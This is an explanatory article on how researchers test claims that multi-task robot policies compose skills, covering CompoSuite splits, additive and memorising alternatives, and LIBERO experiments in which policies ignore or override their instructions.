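# Task similarity and claims of compositional generalisation in multi-task policies

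## Multi-task policies and the claim that they recombine skills

A multi-task policy is a single neural network that controls an agent, usually a robot arm, across many tasks. The tasks tend to share parts. The same arm lifts a box in one task and a plate in another, and both may end up on the same shelf. Researchers train the network on some combinations of these parts and test it on combinations missing from training. When it succeeds, they commonly call the result compositional generalisation, meaning that the network recombined what it had learned about the separate parts. Papers on simulated benchmarks and reports on some of the large robot models of 2026 make this claim. The claim is hard to check because a network can also succeed on a new combination when the new task resembles one from its training.

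### How a policy learns, and how one policy serves many tasks

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. For a robot arm, the observation may be joint angles and object positions, or camera images, and the action is typically a target position for each joint. The rule is now almost always a neural network, which is trained by adjusting its weights until it produces good actions.

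In reinforcement learning, researchers write a reward function that scores each moment of the agent's behaviour, and training adjusts the weights so that the scores rise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the goal as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In the version most common in robotics, the policy π should maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at time step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The network finds high-scoring behaviour by trial and error, which can take millions of steps for a single task.

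The alternative is behavioural cloning, in which the network learns to predict the action that a demonstrator took in each recorded state. *Robot Learning*, a tutorial by Capuano, Pascal and colleagues (2025), treats it as the standard way to reproduce expert demonstrations. It needs no reward function, but it needs a large set of recordings of a human or another policy doing the task well. Offline reinforcement learning combines features of both methods, because the network learns from a fixed set of recordings with reward scores and never acts during training.

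Any of these methods can train one network on many tasks if the network also receives a task description, an input that identifies the current task. Without it, the network would choose the same first action for two tasks that start from the same scene, even if one requires pushing the plate and the other lifting it. The description can be a code with one entry for each part of the task, or a sentence such as "put the plate on the shelf".

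A shared network is attractive because it need not relearn what tasks have in common. If it learns to steer a particular arm in one task, it could use that knowledge in every other task with the same arm. It might even handle a task it had no training data for, if the description identified the task's parts and the network had already learned to handle each one.

### CompoSuite: 256 tasks from 16 parts

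Mendez, Hussing and colleagues (2022) built *CompoSuite*, a set of simulated robot tasks, around this idea. Each task has one robot arm, one object, one obstacle and one objective, with four choices for each, which gives 256 tasks.

| Kind of part | The four choices | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | IIWA, Jaco, Panda, Gen3 | size, arrangement of joints, limits on position and torque |
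| Object | box, hollow box, dumbbell, plate | where and at what angle the gripper can take hold |
| Obstacle | none, wall before the object, doorway before the object, wall before the goal | the region of space that the arm must avoid |
| Objective | pick and place, push, drop in a trash can, place on a shelf | the sequence of steps |

In one task, an IIWA arm must go around a wall, pick up a dumbbell from the left of two bins and place it in the right one. The dumbbell starts upright at a random spot in the left bin, with the wall between it and the robot. The dumbbell's weights are wider than the gripper can open, so the arm has to come in from the side and grip the bar.

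The reward rises in stages: up to 0.2 for bringing the gripper close to the dumbbell, 0.3 for grasping it firmly, up to 0.5 for lifting it, up to 0.7 for approaching the bin and up to 0.9 for lowering the dumbbell. Only a completed task earns the full reward of 1. An attempt lasts at most 500 time steps, and Mendez and colleagues count it as a success if the reward reaches 1 at any step.

The task description is a string of 16 entries, one for each part in the table. Four of them are 1 and the rest are 0. In the ordering that Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, use, the dumbbell task looks like this:

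- arm (IIWA, Jaco, Panda, Gen3): 1 0 0 0
- object (box, dumbbell, plate, hollow box): 0 1 0 0
- obstacle (none, wall before the object, doorway, wall before the goal): 0 1 0 0
- objective (pick and place, push, shelf, trash can): 1 0 0 0

Swapping the IIWA arm for the Jaco moves the 1 in the top row one place to the right and leaves the twelve entries in the other rows unchanged. Each of a task's four parts has three alternatives, so each of the 256 tasks has twelve others that differ from it in exactly one part.

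At every time step the policy receives 93 numbers, including the 16 that describe the task. The others give the state of the robot's joints and fingers and the positions of the object, the obstacle and the goal. Mendez and colleagues deliberately left the shapes of the object and obstacle out of these other readings, so the policy has to get that information from the task description. For example, the wall in front of the object and the doorway stand in the same place but block opposite regions, so the position readings don't distinguish them. The policy outputs eight numbers: seven target angles for the joints and one command that opens or closes the gripper.

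### Training on some combinations and testing on the rest

A held-out combination is a task whose parts all occur in training, but never all together. A policy achieves zero-shot success when it solves such a task without any training data for it. In a typical CompoSuite experiment, researchers draw 224 of the 256 tasks at random for training and test the policy on the remaining 32. Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2023) follow this procedure with recorded data in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. They train the network on a million recorded steps for each of the 224 tasks, then test it in the simulator on the other 32, for which it gets no recordings.

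How much is new in a held-out combination depends heavily on the split. Any given pair of parts, such as the Panda arm and the wall in front of the object, occurs together in 16 of the 256 tasks. A random draw of 32 test tasks will almost never include all 16, so the policy has usually trained on every pair in a test task, but not on all four parts together. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024), which tests a network architecture on several robot benchmarks, instead trains on 240 tasks and holds out the 16 that pair the Panda arm with that wall, so the pair itself is new at test time.

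Mendez and colleagues also propose a much harder split, in which only one training task includes a chosen part. In the version that Hussing and colleagues use for the IIWA arm, the policy trains on one IIWA task and 55 tasks with other arms, and is tested on the other 63 IIWA tasks. The test tasks in all of these splits count as held-out combinations, and papers describe success on any of them in much the same terms.

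*Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) still lists CompoSuite among the benchmarks that explicitly target compositional generalisation.

### Policies that take instructions in words

Most attention in robotics has since moved to vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, restrict the term to models that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes systems that choose from a set of ready-made skills. They count Google's RT-1, trained on about 130,000 recorded episodes of 700 tasks, as the first such model to cover a broad range of robot tasks. Its successor RT-2 started from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the internet, and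 most later designs have done the same.

The training is behavioural cloning on a large scale. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes the shared format: demonstrations that pair images, an instruction and a trajectory of actions. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a report from the company Physical Intelligence, write the objective as

maximise E[ log π(aₜ:ₜ₊ₕ | oₜ₋ₖ:ₜ, Cₜ) ]

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrator's next short run of actions, a, given the recent observations, o, and the context, C. In earlier models, C was just the instruction. In π0.7, which has about five billion parameters, C can also include pictures of the next intermediate goal and labels for the speed and quality of the demonstration. C is still a task description in the sense used for CompoSuite, but it is much more detailed and is not built from a fixed list of parts.

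Specialised models are no longer the only ones used to control robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, a September 2026 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, cites several studies in which general-purpose models issued robot actions directly, with reliability that varied by task.

Ai and colleagues report "strong signs" of compositional generalisation in π0.7. Their example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance they present as new to the model. *Riemann-1.0* (2026), the report on another robot model, uses the term for a test with familiar objects and unfamiliar instructions, such as putting the red cube on the yellow plate.

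### The inference and the doubt about it

Robotics papers use "composition" both for chaining skills one after another and for recombining the elements of a task, as *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) points out. CompoSuite and the cube-and-plate test are about recombining. The reasoning behind most claims of this kind runs as follows:

1. Every part of the test task occurred somewhere in training.
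2. The combination of those parts did not.
3. The policy succeeded on the test task with no training data for it.
4. Therefore the policy composed: it recombined what it had learned about the parts.

Anyone with the list of training tasks can verify that the parts occurred in training and the combination did not, and the policy's success on the combination is measured. Concluding that the policy succeeded by recombining the parts requires a further premise, that this is the only way to solve a new combination. Mendez and colleagues state that premise openly. They hold that zero-shot success requires an agent that has learned how the tasks are built up from parts and can combine the components it already has into a solution. Other papers tend to include the premise in their definition of compositional generalisation. *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) defines the term as an ability to recombine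 learned primitives for new combinations of instructions, but an experimenter records a success rate on those combinations.

CompoSuite's design helps make the premise plausible. It is intended to make a policy that succeeds at one task very unlikely to succeed at another. The objects need different grasps, and the obstacles block different regions. According to the paper, the arms differ enough that a policy for one will not work directly on another. All the variation is in discrete steps, so a policy cannot simply interpolate between, say, a smaller and a larger box.

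Whether the tasks differ enough to test compositional generalisation has to be measured, and Mendez and colleagues raised this doubt themselves. A single policy might solve very similar tasks, in which case generalising among them would take no compositional reasoning. Or, they wrote, the agent might have "found similar tasks in the training set and used the policy for those". They therefore ran checks on their own agents.

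Two choices in the benchmark's design illustrate the problem. When choosing which obstacle to restrict in the harsh split, Mendez and colleagues passed over the option of no obstacle because they considered it trivial to generalise to from any other obstacle. An arm that has learned to detour around a wall can make the same detour when the wall is gone. If "IIWA, dumbbell, no obstacle, pick and place" were held out and the version with the wall were in training, the policy could succeed by repeating what it did before. All the premises in the list would be true, but the conclusion that the policy recombines skills could still be false. Similarly, a robot could meet the basic requirement of a push task, moving the object to the goal, by picking it up and placing it there, so the designers made push attempts end as soon as the robot lifts the object above a small height.

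How well a policy's success rate on held-out combinations predicts its success on others depends on whether it recombines skills or relies on resemblance to training tasks. Success on the tested combinations is some reason to expect success even on combinations that resemble no training task if the policy recombines skills, but that expectation fails if it relies on resemblance. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) notes a precedent in language research, where models can do well on random splits of the data and still fail on new combinations of familiar elements.

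## What composing skills means, and other ways to succeed

Researchers use the word "composition" for abilities that require quite different things of a policy. A policy with none of these abilities can still succeed on some held-out combinations.

### Composition in function, in time and by planning

CompoSuite's designers had functional composition in mind, in which the output of one solved subproblem becomes the input to the next. Mendez and Eaton (2022), in *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks*, compare it to programming, and their formula for the solution to a task amounts to

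f(x) = F₁(F₂(F₃(… x)))

where x is the input and each F solves one subproblem. They point out that one can split any function in this way, so the formula alone excludes nothing. The substantive assumption is that all tasks draw their F's from one common stock. In their example, an agent has learned to count the cats in a picture, to locate the largest cat and to locate the largest dog. If it acquired a separate dog detector and a separate counter along the way, it can count dogs by passing the detector's output to the counter. For a robot arm, the subproblems might be finding where to grip the object, finding the free space around an obstacle, planning a path and driving the joints. The robot has to solve all of them at every time step. Hussing and colleagues likewise describe a chain of computations that ends in one action, and they contrast it with the sequencing of skills over time.

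In sequential composition, the policy performs one skill, then another. In *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained a single policy for a simulated arm on tasks with two cubes to push and on tasks with two switches to flip. They then tested it on tasks with two cubes and two switches. For comparison, they hand-coded a controller that finishes one subtask with a ready-made skill before calling the next. This controller can fail even if every skill works in isolation, because pushing one cube into place may knock another off the table.

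A system can also learn a new order for old skills. In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (2025), a model first learned two response rules without a memory delay, and one of them with the delay. The researchers then froze the network that carries out each phase of a task and let the model learn only which phases to run. It reached about 83% accuracy on the other rule with the delay within 40 trials on average, which is fast but not zero-shot.

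Planning over skills goes further, because the agent predicts what each skill would lead to and uses this to choose the skills and their order. Zhou and colleagues mention a robot that arranges chess pieces. If a piece's target square is occupied, the robot must first move the piece already there. A robot with one pick-and-place skill and a list of target squares has to work out that order itself.

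Which of these counts as reasoning depends partly on usage. *Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition* (Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton, 2022) uses "compositional reasoning" for solving subproblems and combining the solutions, which covers all three. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) uses the phrase for combining known relations into new ones, such as concluding that a > c from a > b and b > c. For robots, the word "reasoning" fits planning best. A policy that receives a code for four parts and passes its input through four matching modules has nothing to infer, because the code specifies the parts and the wiring fixes their order. A planner has to work out an order it wasn't given and reject orders that would fail. Functional and sequential composition can both be real achievements without this inference.

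All three require more than the separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training language models on separate data-structure operations was not enough to teach them to combine the operations. Training on combined tasks also exposed the models to how the operations interact.

### Judging by behaviour or by structure

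Composition can be judged by which tasks a network solves (a behavioural criterion) or by how it computes the solutions (a structural one). Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, rank the evidence in three levels. Accuracy on a held-out test set is the weakest. Tests that vary the structure of the problem, to see whether the network still applies the rule, are stronger. Recovering the rules from the network's internal computations would be the strongest evidence, but they did not attempt this.

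Their results show how far the first two levels can diverge. The networks they studied see 14 examples from a tiny invented language and must translate new phrases. One of them, a Transformer, scored 95.2% on the standard test, but 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of rule forms that also occurred in training. Its accuracy fell to 0% on a simple kind of rule that was absent from training. It also answered both halves of a two-rule chain correctly but failed on the chain itself. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it recombines familiar components without having abstracted the rules. Requiring abstracted rules is a stricter standard for composition than most robot benchmarks apply. Success on a random CompoSuite split, for example, would demonstrate recombination at best.

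Behaviour can also mislead when a system composes but gives the wrong answer. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) describe a system that represents shape and colour separately and combines them, yet labels a blue circle red because it assigns blue a very low probability. They therefore devised an early structural test.

The researchers trained image networks to find the odd one out among four pictures. In one version, each of the three matching pictures showed two shapes, one inside the other and touching it. A network could store a template of the whole arrangement, or it could detect "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results. To find out which, they froze the trained weights and searched for a small subset that could still detect "inside". In a network that composes, this subnetwork should do well on puzzles that depend on "inside" and badly on those that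 depend on "touching". Deleting it from the full network should have the opposite effect. If the network uses a template, performance on the two kinds of puzzle should not differ, because the same weights detect both relations.

The differences were mostly in the direction that composition predicts, both in image networks and in a small language model that judged grammatical agreement. But in an image network trained on number and contact, the weights for number were more widely scattered than those for contact, which formed a small, separable subnetwork. Some of the patterns also did not differ significantly from those in control networks with random weights.

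The method requires researchers to name the subroutines in advance. It also tests whether subroutines are separable, which doesn't show that the network can use them in new combinations. Lepori and colleagues leave the link to compositional generalisation open. They discuss earlier work by Csordás and colleagues, who found separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication in one network but no reuse of subnetworks across contexts. In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026), the experimenters recombined networks' parameter vectors to produce networks that carry out new functions. This comes closer to demonstrating reuse, although the networks did not recombine the vectors themselves.

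Mendez and Eaton found no agreed way to measure how compositional a solution is, and they blame this partly on imprecise definitions. The usual evidence that a robot policy composes skills is its success rate, so it matters what besides composing skills could produce the same rate.

### Four rivals on a grid of sixteen tasks

Suppose that a robot arm works at a table with four small objects and four numbered dishes. Each task names one object and one dish, and the robot must put the object in the dish. The policy trains on 12 of the 16 tasks, and the experimenter holds out the other four:

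| | Dish 1 | Dish 2 | Dish 3 | Dish 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | held out | training | training | training |
| Coin | training | held out | training | training |
| Cork | training | training | held out | training |
| Bolt | training | training | training | held out |

All the objects and dishes are on the table in every task, so only the task description distinguishes one task from another. Each object needs a different grip. The dishes stand in a row, 40 cm apart. An attempt succeeds if the named object comes to rest within 10 cm of the centre of the named dish.

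A policy that composes skills would take the grip from the object's entry in the description and the destination from the dish's entry, and would solve all 16 tasks. Whenever a policy does well on held-out combinations, four other explanations are also possible.

A policy can succeed without composing skills when one behaviour fits every task. That cannot happen in this layout, because a policy that always takes the key to dish 2 solves one task and fails the other 15. Those failures would already show up in training.

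Alternatively, the policy may have learned a separate behaviour for each training task. Given an unfamiliar combination, it would then reuse the behaviour for a neighbour task, a training task that differs in exactly one part. "Key in dish 1" has six neighbours, three with the same object and three with the same dish. Copying "key in dish 2" leaves the key 40 cm from where it should be, and copying "coin in dish 1" delivers the wrong object. This policy therefore fails on all four held-out tasks. In general, the loss from such reuse depends on how much the two tasks differ, and it has a mathematical bound.

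The policy may also add separate contributions from the object and the dish. This works here because the grip depends only on the object, and the destination is the dish's position plus, at most, a small correction for how the object hangs from the gripper.

Finally, the policy may be a table of memorised solutions with one entry per training task. It is perfect on the 12 training tasks but has no entry for the other four. If it uses the closest entry when one is missing, it becomes a policy that copies neighbours.

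With the dishes 40 cm apart, success on all four held-out tasks therefore rules out a single behaviour, neighbour reuse and a memorised table, but it does not rule out a sum.

Now suppose the experimenter pushes the dishes together into a square, with their centres 6 cm apart along each side. The centres of dishes at opposite corners are about 8.5 cm apart, so an object dropped in the middle of any dish lies within 10 cm of the centres of all four. The policy can therefore use the same motion for every dish. Copying "key in dish 2" when the task is "key in dish 1" counts as a success, and the same kind of copying works for the other three held-out tasks.

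| What the policy does | Training tasks solved, dishes apart (of 12) | Held-out tasks solved, dishes apart (of 4) | Held-out tasks solved, dishes together (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombines grip and destination | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Always takes the key to dish 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies a neighbour task with the same object | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Adds contributions from object and dish | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Looks up memorised solutions | 12 | 0 | 0 |

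The tasks have the same parts in both layouts, so any two tasks share as many parts in one layout as in the other. The layouts differ in behavioural similarity, which is how well the behaviour that solves one task scores on another. From "key in dish 2" to "key in dish 1", it is 0 when the dishes are apart and 1 when they are together. From "coin in dish 1" to "key in dish 1", it is 0 in both layouts. Both pairs of tasks share one part out of two, so an experimenter cannot tell from the number of shared parts whether the behaviour from a neighbouring task would be enough to solve another.

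Behavioural similarity can also depend on the direction of transfer. A detour around a wall still works when the wall is removed, but the direct path fails when a wall blocks it.

When the dishes are together, a perfect score on the held-out tasks no longer shows whether a policy composes or copies. Measuring the key's final position could still distinguish the two, because a copying policy leaves the key at least 6 cm from the centre of dish 1. If the experimenter also left only the named object on the table, a policy could solve all 16 tasks without the task description, by picking up that object and dropping it among the dishes.

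### What a sum of contributions can and cannot do

Moving the dishes apart does not expose a policy that adds. Suppose that the dishes' centres are 20, 60, 100 and 140 cm from the left edge of the table. The cork hangs straight down from the gripper, and the key hangs 3 cm to the right, so the gripper has to stop 3 cm short of the dish when it carries the key. If the release point is a sum of one number for the object and one for the dish, three training tasks determine the answer to a held-out one:

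(key, dish 1) = (key, dish 2) + (cork, dish 1) − (cork, dish 2) = 57 + 20 − 60 = 17 cm

This is exactly right, and the policy never trained on the combination.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out when a learner can do no more than add in this way. They analysed kernel models, which keep a fixed representation of the input and learn only how to weight its features. Under certain conditions, such models approximate neural networks well. The analysis assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they have in common, which leaves out physical facts such as the distance between dishes. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the model's response must then take the form

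f(x) = Σ_J f_J(z_J)

where z is the list of parts in the input x, J picks out a group of them (a single part, a pair or a larger group), and f_J assigns a learned value to that group. The sum includes only groups that occurred together in some training input. They call such a response "conjunction-wise additive", a conjunction being a group of parts that occur together.

For inputs with two parts, the response to a training input is f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂. The pair term f₁₂ lets the model fit any training answer. A held-out pair has no such term, so its response is just f₁ + f₂. The model can therefore memorise its training set perfectly and still only be able to add the separate parts' terms on new combinations.

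Sums can also solve some tasks in which context determines which feature matters. In one task that Lippl and Stachenfeld study, the first feature determines the correct category in context 1, and the second feature determines it in context 2. The test inputs contain pairs of features that never occurred together in training. A sum can solve this task with two terms. The term for context and first feature gives that feature's category in context 1 and zero in context 2, and the term for context and second feature does the reverse. A model can learn both terms because every feature occurred with every context in training. Sums can also order two items, since a model can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other.

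A sum of one contribution from the object and one from the dish cannot represent whether the two have the same colour. Suppose that the key, the coin and dishes 1 and 2 are red, and the other objects and dishes are blue. The robot must now also close the dish's lid if the object and the dish have the same colour, and leave it open otherwise. The colours match in all four held-out tasks, so the lid should be closed. In training, however, each object occurred with one dish of its own colour and two of the other, so its contribution leans towards leaving the lid open. The same is true of each dish. The sum therefore gives the wrong answer on every held-out task, even though the rule is simple and the training tasks contain many examples of it.

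Lippl and Stachenfeld's own example of this limit is transitive equivalence, where the model must conclude from A = B and B = C that A = C. For the same reason, the model cannot solve multiplication or a variant of the context task in which two different cues stand for the same context and a feature has occurred with only one of them. A learner that understood that the two cues are equivalent would solve this variant easily.

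Even where a sum could work, training may not find the right one. In an addition task with hidden values from −4 to 4, the kernel model uses the pair term for part of its training answers, and that part is missing at test time. Lippl and Stachenfeld derive the resulting shrinkage:

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of values that occur in training with every possible partner, and S is the weight that the representation gives to each single part. S is one half if the representation does not encode pairs at all. With p = 1 and S = 0.4, m is two thirds, so the model answers 4 when asked for 3 + 3. In the hardest version of the context task, the context cue alone predicts two thirds of the training answers, and some models rely on this shortcut and get every test input wrong.

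The researchers then trained three kinds of deep image network on versions of these tasks built from handwritten digits or photographs. A conjunction-wise sum predicted the networks' responses to new combinations well. The networks underestimated sums and scored below chance on the hardest context task. These were image tasks with a single output, so the results do not carry over directly to a policy that controls an arm for hundreds of steps.

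Lippl and Stachenfeld found that neural networks can do more than add. Networks with very small initial weights, which change their internal representation during training, solve transitive equivalence and come to treat equivalent items identically. On the addition and context tasks, though, the same kind of network still behaved additively. A network may therefore be able to do more than add but not use that ability when adding is enough.

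Adding and memorising can also coexist in one model. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, studied models that learn a ranking with one exception to it. A purely additive model generalises the ranking but cannot store the exception, while the reverse is true of a pure look-up table. Models in between can do both by combining a rank difference with a memorised correction. When Cheng and Lippl finetuned language models on such rankings, the models generalised and made the kinds of errors the theory predicts.

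Whether adding counts as composing depends on the definition. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Rish, 2023) gives the logician Richard Montague's classic definition, in which the meaning of a complex expression is some function of the meanings of its parts. Addition is such a function. Mendez and Eaton also include flat aggregation, in which no component feeds another, among the ways that compositional methods combine solutions. Rydel models composition itself as addition. Each entity has a position, each relation is a displacement, and following two relations in a row means adding their displacements.

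Rydel's experiments also show that additive composition is not automatic. When the training facts did not determine how two relations combined into a third, the networks retrieved between 3% and 11% of the held-out facts. After Rydel added one linking fact and continued training, they retrieved between 77% and 100%.

Training on the dishes can leave a similar gap. Suppose training covered only the key and the coin with dishes 1 and 2, and the cork and the bolt with dishes 3 and 4. One could add 10 cm to the contributions of the key and the coin and subtract 10 cm from those of dishes 1 and 2 without changing the release point for any training task, but the release point for the key in dish 3 would move by 10 cm. One more training task, such as the coin in dish 4, would determine the release points for the remaining seven combinations.

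The main argument against counting a plain sum as composition is that no part's contribution depends on the result of another. The dish contributes the same amount whichever object the robot is holding, whereas in functional composition the path planner receives the grip that an earlier step selected and can adjust to it. A policy that only sums its parts will fail when two of them interact in a way that was absent from its training.

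It seems fairest to call additive success a weak form of composition. The policy reuses what it learned about each part, and it can succeed where every neighbour's behaviour fails. But this gives reason to expect further success only where the parts contribute independently or where any parts that interact occurred together in training.

On CompoSuite's random split, that condition is easy to meet, because training nearly always includes every pair and every group of three parts from a held-out task. A sum could therefore include a correction for how the Jaco arm must grip the plate, for example. It would lack only an adjustment specific to all four parts together, and a policy could score well on the 32 held-out tasks without one.

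## Success without using the task description

A policy that recombines parts needs information about which parts the current task involves. In the dish example, only the description supplies that information when all four objects and all four dishes are on the table. On many benchmarks, a policy can do well without using the description, so success there is poor evidence that the policy recombines the parts the description names.

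A policy can succeed without using the task description if one behaviour satisfies every task. For instance, if the dishes are pushed together, a robot with enough time could solve every task by carrying all four objects, one after another, to the middle of the square.

A policy can also succeed without using the task description if the scene makes the task obvious. If only the named object and the named dish are on the table, the policy can put the object it sees in the dish it sees. Such a policy might still combine a grip from one training task with a destination from another, but it uses only the image to choose them. If there are two objects on the table, it cannot tell which one the user wants.

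### When the description is redundant

Both cases fall under a definition from meta-learning, which trains networks to learn new tasks from a few examples. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call tasks mutually exclusive if no single model can solve all of them. For each task, the network receives a small training set D and must predict the output for a new input x*. Researchers who train image classifiers this way usually renumber the classes for each task, so cats may be class 1 in one task and class 3 in the next. The network cannot tell a cat's current class number from the photograph alone, so it has to use D.

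Without such a precaution, D can become redundant. One of the paper's examples is estimating how far an object in a picture is rotated from its standard pose, which the examples in D reveal. If training covers only a few objects, the network can memorise the standard pose of each, recognise the object in x* and ignore D. It then does well in training but fails on a new object, because only D could reveal that object's standard pose. Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

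I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0

where ŷ* is the network's prediction and θ stands for its trained weights. I is the mutual information, here the amount that D reveals about the prediction once x* and θ are known. The networks they tested frequently converged to this solution, and in some cases performed almost at random on new tasks.

A robot's task description plays the same role as D. The definition allows the single model to use its input, so it covers both the robot that carries everything to the middle and the robot that infers the task from what is on the table. According to *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021), one function for all tasks is the simplest solution whenever the tasks allow it. Yin and colleagues consider such a function more complex, because the weights must store what D would have supplied, so they penalise information in the weights.

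A policy can solve even mutually exclusive tasks without using the whole description. Suppose the dishes are together but the robot has time to move only one object. No single behaviour now solves all 16 tasks, but the same motion still works for every dish, so the policy can ignore the dish's entry in the description. Yin and colleagues note that a network that memorises can still handle new inputs on tasks similar to those in training. A policy could thus achieve zero-shot success on a similar task without using its description.

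Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the case in which the scene gives the task away in terms of uncertainty. For an instruction ℓ, an image v and an action a,

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known. It sets an upper limit on how strongly instruction and action can be related beyond what the image explains. Suppose the 12 training tasks with the dishes are equally frequent. With everything on the table, the uncertainty is log₂ 12, about 3.6 bits. If the named object is there without the other objects, three dishes remain possible and the uncertainty falls to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. If only the named object and the named dish are there, it is zero.

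A high value does not guarantee that the instruction matters. When the robot carries every object to the middle, all 3.6 bits of information in the instruction remain uncertain given the image, but the robot's actions do not depend on the instruction.

Lian and colleagues argue that in many robot datasets the image nearly determines the instruction, because operators tend to record one task repeatedly in a fixed scene. If the image shows a cabinet, for example, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet". Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, add that each demonstration contains an image-action pair for every frame but only one instruction. They argue that this imbalance encourages a network to predict actions from visual cues.

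When the image and the instruction each identify the task in the training data, a policy could learn to use either one, so experimenters have to test which it uses.

### The LIBERO suites

Many of these tests use LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots learn tasks one after another, and supplied 50 human demonstrations for each task. The simulator counts an attempt as a success when conditions such as "the soup is in the basket" hold. Researchers now commonly fine-tune a vision-language-action model on the demonstrations and test it on the same tasks, so a model can score well without being tested on any held-out combination.

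Most papers report results on four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Object, the robot puts a different grocery item in a basket in each task. *TGRPO* (2025) lists alphabet soup, cream cheese and ketchup among the items. Each task has its own arrangement of the target and other items. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and the instruction identifies the right one by its location. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks have the same objects in the same layout and differ only in the goal, such as turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. LIBERO-Long consists of longer tasks.

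Lian and colleagues trained a policy on all four suites with the instructions hidden and compared it with one that received them:

| Suite | What differs between tasks | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | the target item and the arrangement around it | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | the position of the target bowl | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | the longer task and its scene | 86.0% | 92.0% |
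| Goal | only the goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The 9.8% success rate on LIBERO-Goal is about what a policy would score if it did the same one of the ten tasks every time. On the other three suites, the scene alone is nearly enough for a policy to succeed without the task description.

They found a similarly small gap on RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, where the policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts and the one with instructions in 47.8%. Their evidence from more varied recordings of real robots is weaker. They call the training errors comparable, but the error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. In SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the recordings, the policy without instructions had almost no success, while the same kind of model with instructions reached 55.2%.

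LangForce, their remedy, adds a term to the training objective:

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The term is large when the instruction is easier to recover from the image and action together than from the image alone. Training with this term raised success in SimplerEnv to 66.5%.

Training a policy without instructions tests whether a benchmark requires them. The 99.6% on LIBERO-Object shows that a policy can solve that suite without language, but a policy trained with instructions may still use them. To find out, experimenters have to change the instructions given to a policy that was trained with them.

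### Removing and swapping the instruction

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed LIBERO in seven ways, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average across ten models, the second-smallest drop of the seven. For OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open model OpenVLA, the drop was only 15.6 points. The model might have interpreted the new wording correctly, relied on a few keywords, or hardly used the instructions at all.

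When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Object barely changed. They report a clear loss only on LIBERO-Long, which they attribute to long tasks needing more guidance. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes the same study as showing a large loss on LIBERO-Goal. That account fits better with the results of Lian and colleagues, whose policy without instructions failed on Goal and did well on Long.

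A blank instruction cannot show whether the policy would do something else if told to. Fei and colleagues also changed the LIBERO-Object instructions to name another item in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success on the new target fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the attempts they examined, the robot went for the original item. Policies tested on LIBERO-PRO, another benchmark derived from LIBERO, showed similar persistence when the instructions were corrupted.

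Xie and Alanwar compared the suites in 21,350 attempts with OpenVLA-OFT. They started the policy in one task's scene and gave it the instruction for another task that was possible there. They also degraded the instruction in steps, first paraphrasing it, then removing words, then using random letters and finally leaving it blank. To see which task the robot carried out, they checked the success conditions of every task in the suite and recorded the first task whose conditions were met. They repeated the tests with π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, in another 5,400 attempts.

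| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, swapped instruction: does the instructed task | 97% | 97% |
| Goal, swapped instruction in random letters or blank: does the instructed task | 10–13% | 7–12% |
| Object, swapped instruction: does the instructed task | 0–1% | 28% |
| Object, swapped instruction: does the scene's usual task | 97–100% | 30% |
| Object, random letters or blank: success | 97–100% | 62–72% |
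| Spatial, random letters or blank: success | 61–64% | 76–79% |

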